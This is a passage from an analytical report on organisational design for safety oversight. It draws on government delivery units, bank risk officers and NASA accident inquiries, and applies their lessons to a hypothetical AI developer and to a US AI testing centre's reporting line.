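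Gold concludes that an ineffective unit can leave ministers wrongly believing that somebody is watching. Critics of the three lines model make much the same complaint. A unit that checks whether a programme is on schedule may also never check whether it is dangerous, and strong backing from the prime minister would not by itself change that.

### The British unit

Tony Blair created the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001. He was frustrated by how little progress his first government had made on its promises, and he had no way to track what departments were doing about them. Michael Barber, who had run a similar team in the education department, became its head. Both teams borrowed from the New York Police Department, where in the 1990s a small group had analysed crime data and pressed commanders about the results until they improved.

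The unit sat in the Cabinet Office and began with a short list of targets in health, education, crime and transport, including hospital waits and late trains. Former staff told researchers that it did well early on because the targets were few, easy to measure and close to what its members knew. Barber also took care to solve problems together with departments, which tend to be suspicious of any new central team.

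Its remit then widened to a large set of targets that cut across departments. The unit grew quickly to keep up and lost its reputation for expertise. It also moved from the Cabinet Office to the Treasury. Given the Treasury's power, the move need not have reduced the unit's influence, but it took the unit out of the department that directly serves the prime minister. Political backing weakened too. Gold judges that the unit had become far less effective by 2010, but her account doesn't show how much each change contributed to the decline.

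David Cameron's coalition government abolished it that year. The new ministers associated the unit with targets imposed from above and wanted to decentralise. Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible, later called the decision "a terrible mistake". In 2012 the government set up an Implementation Unit in the Cabinet Office, which revived many of the old tools under a name not associated with Labour. It tracked groups of programmes that contributed to a shared result, and the government later added taskforces of ministers to take responsibility for the main priorities. By 2017 six Whitehall departments had their own delivery units.

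Letwin's testimony carries some weight because he was admitting an error. He mainly praised the new unit's ability to find things out. When a policy was failing, he said, its small team often got further in explaining the failure within weeks than the responsible department had in a year. That is a good reason to want such a unit, but it doesn't show whether services improved faster because of it.

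### Tanzania and Malaysia

Tanzania's Big Results Now programme, launched in 2013, had strong backing from President Jakaya Kikwete. Every participating ministry reported directly to him, according to the Education Commission's *Deliberate Disrupters* (2023). The programme covered education and five other sectors, and its aims included an 80 per cent pass rate in primary and secondary schools by 2016.

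The unit struggled to hire staff from the start. It recruited mainly from outside government, vetting took most of a year, and after twelve months it had filled only 37 per cent of its posts. It had many senior people and few analysts, so it used consultants for routine work when they should have been training its staff. Despite this, it came under pressure to take on more sectors. The president was supposed to hold monthly stocktakes but held them about once a quarter, and they stopped before the 2015 general election. Between August 2015 and June 2016 the unit lost its chief executive, his deputy and four directors. The government had announced the unit's closure by the time Gold's report came out.

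Tanzania had modelled its unit on Malaysia's Performance Management and Delivery Unit (PEMANDU) and built it with help from Malaysian staff. PEMANDU opened in 2009 and had about 100 people. Its ties to ministries lasted longer than those of most delivery units, probably in part because of how it made plans. It ran "labs" in which officials, frontline staff, businesses and charities worked for up to nine weeks on a detailed plan for one priority. Treasury and planning officials joined halfway through to advise on what future budgets could cover. The participants then took personal responsibility for carrying out parts of the plan, so ministries answered to PEMANDU for promises their own people had made.

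PEMANDU also kept the same chief executive from its creation, placed a small team in the head of government's building, and had outside auditors check its results every year. Even so, a new prime minister dismantled it after the government changed in 2018. Its ties to ministries lasted several years longer than those of Tanzania's unit, but they did not outlast their political sponsor.

Malaysia and Tanzania used the same basic design and both had support at the top, which makes the comparison more useful than most. To explain Malaysia's better results, the Education Commission points to its stable economy, reasonably well-run civil service and existing practice of managing by results. Tanzania's unit had too few analysts, struggled to keep senior staff and got too little time with the president. An AI developer that copies a rival's safety structure could be similarly disappointed if it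 lacks the people to operate it.

Sierra Leone tried to fix weak ties differently, by posting staff outside the central office. Ministry staff had complained that its first unit, which ran from 2008 to 2010, scolded them and gave them little help. The president's new team of 2015 posted two people to ministries for each of seven priorities and three to each of 14 district councils, 56 in all. The government had learned from the Ebola epidemic that local authorities could find and solve problems that officials in the capital could not. These postings are the closest parallel to embedded safety staff in Gold's comparison. Gold reports that the arrangement was transforming the team's work, but she made that judgement early and gives no figures for its effect.

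### Credited results and measured effects

Supporters of delivery units can point to large improvements in several places. In Punjab, attendance among vaccinators rose from 22 per cent to over 90 per cent between 2014 and 2015, after a monitoring unit began tracking the immunisation programme by satellite positioning. The number of people in the UK waiting more than a year for surgery fell from over 40,000 to below 10,000 between 2001 and 2003. Reported street crime in Malaysia fell by 35 per cent in a year, and infant deaths in Maryland fell from 8 to 6.5 per 1,000 births over six years.

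Each of these figures compares a service before and after a unit got involved, so we can only guess what would have happened without the unit. Blair's government, for instance, had increased spending on public services in its first term, and new money can take years to shorten a queue. The Punjab figure measures whether vaccinators turned up, but not how many more children they vaccinated. Gold is also cautious about the results, noting that few units measure their own impact, that the problems a unit averted are hard to count, and that people may manipulate figures when their reputations depend on them.

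DeliverEd, the research programme behind *Deliberate Disrupters*, looked more closely at what happens inside a government. *The Role of Delivery Approaches in Education Systems Reform* (Bell, Leaver and colleagues, 2023) combines its studies of Ghana, Jordan, Pakistan and Sierra Leone. The Tanzanian study was still in progress. The researchers read policy documents and interviewed officials at the centre and usually in the districts. In two countries they also did statistical work. They searched worldwide for delivery units and similar routines and found 152 in 80 countries, of which 142 were units.

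Bell and colleagues found that the units were fairly effective at the centre of government, where they drew attention to priorities, improved coordination between national bodies and secured changes to rules and structures. In Jordan, units in the royal court and the prime minister's office removed the financial and legal obstacles to the country's first teacher education programme. In Ghana, the education minister signed annual performance contracts with the heads of six agencies, and later with the heads of all 17. The agencies became clearer about who was responsible for what.

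The units had much less effect on district officials and schools. Many people there answered to several superiors, or lacked the money or authority to do what the centre wanted. Data went to leaders to help them decide and seldom came back in a form that a head teacher could use. Even at the centre, figures helped more when officials used them to solve problems together than when leaders used them to reward and punish people. Most of the new habits disappeared when a political leader left or outside funding ended, particularly where the unit was separate from the ordinary civil service and employed people on special contracts.

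The programme's final report reaches similar conclusions and states more bluntly that the units mostly failed to improve pupils' learning and that many did not measure it. It also states that Blair's unit "quickly improved" examination results, but this is a before-and-after comparison, which leaves the cause in doubt. Neither report compares delivery units with other ways of improving management, and Bell and colleagues warn readers not to treat their work as a case for or against using the units. The British aid ministry paid for the research and had also funded Ghana's unit, but the findings show little sign of an attempt to please it.

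### The schools of Punjab

Punjab is the best case for measuring the effect of pressure from the top, because the pressure was strong and the records are unusually good. From December 2011 to May 2018, the province monitored about 52,000 public schools every month. Inspectors arrived on random, unannounced dates and recorded how many teachers and pupils were present and whether the water, electricity, toilets and boundary wall were in order. From 2016, they also gave a few pupils short tests in mathematics, English and Urdu. The inspectors worked for a separate branch of the education department, so local managers did not assess their own schools.

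Each local education officer looked after a cluster of about 20 schools, called a markaz. Every month senior district managers received a report that coloured each cluster green, orange or red on each measure, and they reprimanded officers whose clusters were red. The chief minister, who headed the provincial government, chaired the meetings about the districts and attended all 39 of them. At these meetings the worst-performing districts faced questions in front of their peers. The chief minister's close involvement makes this a very strong test of the value of a senior champion.

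Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues (2025), in *Command and Can't Control*, asked whether clusters that received more red flags did better afterwards. Their basic equation is

outcome next year = β × red flags this year + other factors

where β is the effect of one more flag, and the other factors include fixed differences between clusters, changes that affected every school in a given year, and trends in each district. The equation alone could mislead, because clusters with many flags tend to have other troubles that also affect next year's results. The researchers therefore relied on near misses. If the line for teacher attendance were 90 per cent, a cluster at 89.8 would get a flag and one at 90.2 would not, though the gap might come down to one teacher's cold. For each of the nine school months they noted whether a cluster had fallen just below the line, and they used only the variation in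 flags that came from these close calls. Clusters on either side of the line had looked alike before the flagging, as the method requires.

The extra flags had almost no effect. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.2 more flags a year for teacher attendance, raised the share of teachers present by a tenth of a percentage point. In a school with ten teachers, that is one more teacher present on one day in every hundred. The effects on pupils' attendance, school facilities and the three test scores were also below one percentage point. The estimates were precise, with all standard errors below a fifth of a point, so any true effect on teacher attendance is unlikely to exceed about half a point.

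Gulzar and colleagues also checked whether officials had tried to act on the flags. Education officials did not visit flagged schools more often, and the department did not replace more head teachers or district heads. Clusters with more attendance flags received budgets 15 to 18 per cent larger, but the increase was only about 60 dollars a year per school, and spending on running the schools did not rise with it.

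A chief minister who looked only at his monthly reports would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because red clusters usually recovered. Suppose a Larkfield product averages ten reported failures a month, with random variation, and the chief executive summons its manager whenever the figure reaches 15. The next month's figure will usually be closer to ten whether or not she says anything, but she sees the improvement and concludes that the meetings work. In Punjab, clusters just below the threshold also recovered, as did similar clusters that had not been flagged. The researchers suggest that this illusion may help explain why the government kept the scheme for more than six years.

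Every school in the study was under the scheme, so the study could only compare more flags with fewer. It would not detect an effect if inspections and public reprimands had made all officials work harder from the start. Gulzar and colleagues think it more plausible that officials did not respond. They note that the worst districts tended to stay at the bottom of the ranking, but a ranking can stay the same while everyone in it improves. Teacher attendance also averaged 93 per cent, which left little room for improvement, and clusters close to the line may have had no particular problem to fix. A flag might achieve more where schools were in serious trouble. An earlier, smaller study in the same province found that flagging poor health facilities improved staff attendance.

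### Pressure without the means to respond

A natural explanation for the Punjab result is that local officials could not do what the chief minister wanted. Civil service rules stopped senior managers from tying local officers' pay to results, and Bell and colleagues found that district staff elsewhere also lacked money and authority. In the earlier calculation, the share of hazards corrected is the share noticed multiplied by the share acted on. Punjab noticed nearly everything but acted on so little that the product was close to zero, so more inspection could have added very little.

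The figures for visits complicate this. Neither visits nor teachers' attendance changed, even though an extra visit to a struggling school takes little effort and local managers had the authority to influence attendance. Perhaps officers already had as many schools as they could manage. But the pressure may also have weakened as it passed down the hierarchy. A district head whom the chief minister shames in front of his colleagues has a strong reason to act, while an officer three levels below him is told off by one superior. The evidence shows that frontline work can stay almost unchanged even with an engaged leader and excellent data, but it doesn't settle whether officers lacked the means or the motive to act.

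A safety team at an AI developer could easily reproduce these conditions. It might send the chief executive a monthly list of products with unresolved hazards, and the chief executive might press the product heads about it. If the engineers have no time scheduled for repairs, or only the product heads feel the pressure, the results from Punjab suggest that the list will look much the same a year later. The chief executive would then do better to provide time and money for repairs than to press the product heads harder. However, software engineers may respond faster than a provincial school system, and a single company has a shorter chain of command, so the size of the effect in Punjab doesn't predict its size at an AI developer.

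### A move towards the White House

A recent change in the United States applies the advice about staying close to the leader to a body that evaluates AI. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news site The Information reported on 12 October 2026 a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the science policy director and the national cyber director at the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

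On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two anonymous former government officials said that the centre's connection to the White House was informal, and that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report to an office there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

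Some people expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from the move. It would benefit from both, since it receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions about AI. Gold's comparison supports that reasoning for a delivery unit, which needs the leader's attention to get anything done.

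Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Gold's conditions hardly address this concern about independence. Closeness to the leader does a delivery unit little harm because both want the same result, but an evaluator may have to report that a model is dangerous when the leader wants it released. An informal reporting line makes the leader's influence harder to trace, since it needs no published terms.

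The centre has also stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August, after the commerce secretary's invitation to the White House officials but before either news report, so the timing doesn't show whether the new arrangement played a part. Nobody yet knows what effect the change will have. A larger budget would support the hopeful reading, and a published evaluation that embarrassed the administration or a major developer would weaken the critics' case considerably.

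## Statistical studies of companies

The effects of where a checking function sits are easier to measure in banks than in governments. Listed banks in the United States describe their executives and committees in annual filings, and many have a chief risk officer, who oversees risks across the bank. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit all of them at once, so researchers could compare where each bank had placed its risk officer in the organisation beforehand with how much the bank lost.

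The parallel with safety is imperfect because a risk officer mainly protects a bank and its shareholders from losses, while a safety mandate also covers harm to outsiders. A bank that sold mortgages that harmed its customers, but lost no money itself, would do well in most of these studies.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) provide the most direct evidence on reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They read American banks' filings for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and recorded whether the risk officer sat on the executive board and whether the bank had a dedicated risk committee. For the larger banks, they also recorded whether the officer reported to the board of directors, the chief executive or neither. They measured what shareholders gained or lost between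 July 2007 and December 2008. They had basic information on 372 banks but details of reporting lines for only 85.

Shareholders lost about 38 per cent whether or not the risk officer had a seat on the executive board. Losses differed greatly with the reporting line. The 85 banks lost an average of 26 per cent of their share value. The study compared banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, with banks in neither group. After allowing for size, capital, lending and other characteristics, the first group did 24 to 33 percentage points better and the second did 28 to 37 points worse. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

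Aebi and colleagues explain this by a conflict of interest. A chief executive wants growth, which a risk officer may have to restrain, so an officer who works for the chief executive may struggle to get risks taken seriously. They recommend putting the two executives on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board, and acknowledge that this could cost a bank some profit in ordinary years. (One of the three worked in risk management at a large bank, so he had a professional interest in the standing of risk officers.)

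The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few banks. Seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, the group's average would have fallen by ten points.

Of the other 72 banks, some had no chief risk officer, and 20 had one on the executive board whom the researchers placed in neither category. Those 20 officers may have reported to a finance director, as heads of risk usually did before the crisis, or the filings may not have made clear whom they reported to. A later team using the same kinds of filings could not tell whom risk officers reported to.

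The results for boards make the finding harder to interpret. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to make as much money as possible for shareholders, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. If so, it is odd that reporting to such a board protected a bank. Perhaps boards took fewer risks when a risk officer warned them in person. But the few banks that created this reporting line may have had unusually careful owners and managers, who would have avoided the worst investments anyway.

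To allow for such old habits, the researchers also accounted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 financial crisis. The results for reporting lines still held among the 75 banks that existed then, which makes it somewhat less likely that a permanent difference in caution fully explains them. The researchers could find no statistical method that would rule out other differences between the banks.

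Their figures on risk committees give reason for caution about formal structures. In the main comparison, having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, and each meeting a year with a return about five points higher. A bank with a committee was therefore predicted to do better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. A committee that rarely meets fits Meyer and Rowan's description of decoupling. Only about 20 banks in this group had a risk committee, however, so the exact break-even point means little.

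### An index of seniority

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied fewer banks over a much longer period. They collected six measures of risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009 for the 72 listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks).

| Measure | How Ellul and Yerramilli coded it |
|---|---|
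| Risk officer | Whether anyone was responsible for risk across the whole bank |
| Rank | Whether that person was an executive officer |
| Top-five pay | Whether that person was among the five best-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, excluding shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay |
| Committee experience | Whether an independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance |
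| Committee activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average across the banks |

They combined the six into one index:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where each x is one of the measures and each w is its weight. A technique called principal component analysis sets the weights so that the index captures as much as possible of the variation the measures share. If banks with highly paid risk officers also tend to have busy committees, both measures get substantial weight, while one that varies on its own gets little. This saves the researchers from deciding how many committee meetings are worth a place among the best-paid executives.

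The index measures the risk officer's seniority and the board's attention. None of its six parts records whom the officer reports to, so the index cannot confirm the result on reporting lines, though people could easily read both studies as evidence for "independence".

The pay measure is also rough, because banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and a risk officer was among them in just a fifth of the yearly observations. For other risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. Where a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay or a similar estimate. They argue that these estimates should make any relationship between seniority and risk harder to detect, which makes their positive findings more persuasive.

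The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Across the sample this averaged 4.7 per cent. The basic equation is

tail risk this year = β × index last year + other factors

and β turned out to be negative. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical-sized difference between banks, went with tail risk 5.4 per cent lower in the simplest version. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, the figure was 13.2 per cent. A bank that would have fallen by 4.7 per cent on its worst days would thus fall by 4.4 or 4.1 per cent. That is a useful reduction for a bank, but far smaller than the gaps Aebi and colleagues reported, and more believable for it.

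Banks that scored well on the index just before the crisis came through it better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and much higher profits, though Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects. In ordinary years they found no relationship between the index and shareholders' returns. Investors seem to have noticed the value of risk management only in the crisis, which gives a chief executive little reason to pay for it in advance.

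It is less clear what the risk officers prevented. In a first comparison, banks with strong risk functions held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how heavily the very largest banks had invested in them. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study of mortgage lenders that is closer to the daily work of lending. It found that where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay, borrowers defaulted less often on the company's loans.

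### When a specialist makes other people less careful

Appointing a risk officer may have led some banks to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) notes that many banks appointed risk officers around 2000 and that their holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan, and banks can use them to insure against losses or to gamble. The study covered 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that appointing a risk officer was associated with greater use of the new derivatives.

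One of their two explanations concerns what the experts wanted. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said risk officers had "rebranded themselves". They no longer aimed to keep risk as low as possible, and instead helped banks earn more by cutting the safety margin between the risks the banks took and the risks they were allowed to take. Derivatives were a convenient way to bring a bank right up to the limit.

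The other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something creditable to feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. On this account, a bank's other managers become less watchful once it has appointed a risk officer, as critics of the three lines model fear. The University of Toronto compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. That comparison fits only the first explanation, because licensing can happen even when the risk officer is conscientious.

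Whether licensing cancels the benefit of an appointment depends on how careless people become. Suppose Larkfield's engineers catch 60 of every 100 hazards, and a new safety team catches half of those they miss, raising the total to 80. If the engineers then test less and catch only 40, the team finds 30 of the remaining 60, and the total is still 70. The benefit disappears only if the engineers' catch falls to 20, because the team then finds 40 and the total returns to 60. The appointment could therefore be worthwhile even if licensing occurs. Larkfield could monitor licensing by counting how many hazards engineers find before the safety team does.

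The finding may be compatible with that of Ellul and Yerramilli, who associate strong risk management with less risk. Their index combines the presence of a risk officer with the officer's power. Only 40 per cent of their banks had a risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so differences in the index by then came from rank, pay and the committee. Appointing an officer might make traders less careful, while a powerful officer might restrain them. If both effects exist, risk would be highest in banks whose risk officer has no power to stop trades.

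Banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse even than the mixed group, which included banks with no risk officer. All six of these officers sat on the executive board, so a lack of seniority is unlikely to be the problem. The explanation based on the experts' own aims fits better, because a senior officer who answers to a growth-minded chief executive has good reason to help the bank grow. With only six banks, this explanation is little more than a guess.

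The studies also measure different things, and a bank can hold more derivatives without being more likely to suffer large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with bigger derivatives trading businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, and that the amount of trading had almost no relationship with tail risk. But they counted derivatives trading as a whole, and new, untested contracts may have been more dangerous than the rest.

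The order of events could also be misleading. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has a reason to hire a risk officer first, so its use of derivatives would grow after the appointment even if the officer made nobody careless. A related paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), identifies chief executives and fund managers as further influences. If the same investors wanted banks to have both modern risk management and higher returns, appointments and derivatives would have risen together for that reason.

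The licensing claim is about how traders and their managers behave, but the bank studies mostly measure balance sheets and share prices. A direct test would compare what those people did before and after the appointment, such as how often they questioned a trade or asked for a second opinion. I expect some effect of this kind in an AI developer too, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the safety team's own work.

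### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stronger test. The act and the rules that followed it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the committee. The banks had until 2015 to comply. Some already had these arrangements, while others adopted them because they had to.

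Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared the two groups from 2005 to 2015. Their estimate is

effect = change in risk at banks forced to adopt − change in risk at banks that already complied

For committees, the researchers could compare 14 banks that had to change with 38 that did not. For risk officers, they had only four banks that had to change and 19 that did not. They measured risk by the volatility of a bank's daily share returns. Subtracting the second group's change in risk from the first group's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the act's many other rules.

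Volatility fell in both groups after the act, and forcing banks to create a committee made no measurable difference. Banks forced to appoint a risk officer ended up with higher volatility relative to the others, by 23 per cent of the typical bank's level. This is weak evidence for licensing because it comes from four banks and disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Banks that already had a risk officer or committee had seen a larger rise in volatility during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. A similar return to normal made red flags look effective in Punjab.

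The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it and again found no effect of committees. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line for a similar comparison of risk officers.

They later extended the data to 2018 and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new arrangements were associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent and significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, with no significant effect in the other 83 per cent. Chance alone would produce about as many favourable results as they found. Unfavourable results were more frequent than chance would produce, but all 120 versions use the same small set of banks, so they are far from independent.

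This is the best-designed of the bank studies, and it gives little reason to expect that requiring a job title will reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have appointed people without giving them power. They also consider whether closer attention led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged. The word "risk" appeared about 170 times in the average bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but mentions did not increase significantly more at the banks that had to change.

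The study provides much less evidence about how powerful a risk officer should be. It tests whether having an officer or a committee matters, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also covers rank and pay, so both results can be right. The banks it covers had also put off these arrangements until the law required them, and a company that wants a safety team might use the same structure very differently.

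### Self-selection and a better test

Companies choose where to put their safety and risk staff, and the reasons for the choice may also affect how much harm they cause. Researchers call this self-selection. For example, an industry might have 100 AI developers, half of them cautious and half bold. Each year 10 per cent of the cautious companies and 30 per cent of the bold ones have a serious incident, wherever they put the safety lead. If the safety lead reports to the board at 40 of the cautious companies and ten of the bold ones, those 50 companies will have seven incidents a year and the other 50 will have 13. Reporting to the board will appear to cut incidents almost by half, even though it has no effect in this example.

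The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make a harmless arrangement look dangerous. This happens if the companies that take more risks know they are doing so and are the ones that strengthen the safety lead's position. Ellul and Yerramilli considered both possibilities. A bank's culture might make it careful in everything, or a bank planning risky business might hire strong risk managers to handle it.

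In the years after the 1998 crisis, banks whose shares had fallen hardest on their worst days had weaker risk functions, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that lasting differences in culture affect both risk and risk management, as in the first example.

For their larger estimate, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks but not of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. Banks with strong risk functions were more likely to have replaced their chief executive in the previous year, and a cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell risky investments at the same time. The researchers controlled for whether a bank had a new chief executive, but not for that person's attitude to risk.

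Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to isolate changes that a bank made because similar banks had made them, since these should depend less on its own appetite for risk. But similar banks may all be responding to the same warning from a regulator, which could reduce risk directly. The researchers conclude that changes in appetite for risk cannot explain the whole relationship, but accept that the two are very difficult to separate.

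A better test would look at companies that moved their risk function for reasons unrelated to how cautious they were. Dodd-Frank came close to making this possible, but it affected whether companies had a risk function more than where they placed it. A more informative rule would require companies above a certain size to move existing risk officers from one reporting line to another, with deadlines that vary by company. Researchers could then compare companies that had made the change with similar ones that had not yet made it.

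There are too few AI developers for statistical studies to work well. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 170 companies with each arrangement to detect the example's difference of 14 per cent against 26 per cent. Far fewer companies train the most advanced models, and serious incidents have many causes.

A large developer could learn more by comparing its own teams. Larkfield might take 20 product teams of similar size and give each an embedded safety engineer. The head of product would set the engineer's pay and promotion in ten teams chosen at random, and the chief executive would in the other ten. Larkfield could plant a known number of harmless faults in the software and record how many the engineers noticed and how many the teams fixed. After six months the two groups could swap arrangements. Engineers would talk to colleagues in other teams, which would make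 the comparison less reliable, and some would guess its purpose. Larkfield would also learn little about whether anyone would hold back its most important release, because that decision comes up too rarely to test in this way.

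## Accident inquiries in aerospace and oil

Decisions about whether to hold back an important launch are too rare to study by experiment, but accident inquiries examine individual cases in detail. Investigators read e-mails, minutes and budgets that an organisation would not normally publish, and they question the people involved. After disasters at the US space agency NASA, the oil company BP and the aircraft maker Boeing, they examined how much power the people responsible for safety had and whom they reported to. All three organisations then changed their reporting lines. NASA's case is the most informative because investigators traced the position of its safety staff back to the 1960s and its changes have been in place for about twenty years.

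### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

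NASA had already had several chances to fix the structure. In 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground, Congress required it to create separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw helped to pay for them. In 1986, after the shuttle Challenger broke apart, a presidential commission led by William Rogers recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, and be independent of its programmes.

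NASA opened the office a month later and gave its head the rank the commission wanted but not the direct authority, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted. Each field centre kept its own safety organisation, which still got most of its money from the programmes it checked. Congressional auditors objected to this in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 1999 a review team again found that the safety organisation wasn't independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed that a launch should need three "keys", one of them held by an independent safety office. NASA had followed the 1986 advice on formal structure but not on funding or authority, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

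By 2003 each NASA programme bought safety services from its field centre, so the shuttle programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. The head of the Johnson Space Center's shuttle safety division was also the shuttle programme's safety manager, and he represented headquarters at critical points. Before each launch he organised the review that updated headquarters on safety concerns, so he was assessing his own work.

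At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, quality inspectors belonged to the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The board feared that the inspectors would become too familiar with the programme to judge it well, but it considered safety practices on the shop floor effective. Analysis of the shuttle as a whole was weaker, because nobody in the programme's management was responsible for a complete picture of its risks.

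### What the board documented and what it inferred

Launch film showed the foam hitting Columbia, and a team of engineers set out to assess the damage. They asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission managers discussed the subject for three minutes. Worried e-mails from engineers at two centres never reached those managers. Safety staff attended both groups' meetings but were largely silent.

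The board documented all of this, along with the funding arrangements and the overlapping jobs. To explain the silence, it inferred that safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for money and information could not challenge it effectively. That is plausible, and the auditors had made a similar argument 13 years earlier. But in its chapter on organisational causes, the board did not identify any safety officer who kept quiet to protect a budget.

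Two other explanations fit the same facts. The safety staff could not do detailed analysis themselves, so they could either approve the engineers' work or argue with people who nearly always knew more. They resembled Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who rubber-stamps what an informed subordinate proposes. Over 22 years of flying, NASA had also come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and safety staff might have believed this even if headquarters had paid them. Independent funding would remove the financial pressure on safety staff, but it would not by itself supply laboratories and analysts or persuade anyone to question a belief that nearly all their colleagues shared.

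The people who saw the danger were engineers. The board called the damage team's lack of connection to the mission's managers "the single most compelling reason" for the poor communication. The engineers lacked a formal link to those managers, and an independent safety office would have helped only if they had thought to go to it. In terms of the earlier calculation, a reasonably high share of hazards was noticed in this case, but none were acted on.

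### The Navy's submarines as a model

The board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who own the technical requirements, have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and alone can grant exceptions, which NASA calls waivers. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The equivalent at Larkfield would be a rule against selling any model that fails certain tests, with exceptions granted only by a senior engineer whom the product division neither pays nor promotes.

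The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly. The board separately recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have its own budget and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

The idea came largely from the US Navy. The submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, and two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until it passed its checks. A project manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the engineers who own the requirement and a separate organisation that verifies compliance. The programme is fairly well protected from budget cuts, and it trains staff extensively on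 past losses.

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and senior headquarters staff regularly rotate into field jobs. When nobody at a meeting disagrees, its managers are supposed to look for objections themselves. The engineers responsible for the reactors are also responsible for their safety, which is not left to a separate office. The board admired the engineers' independence from the managers who worry about cost and schedule.

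The board's remaining model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in writing that each is ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for the launches it checked, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The difference may be partly because the Air Force used better-proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

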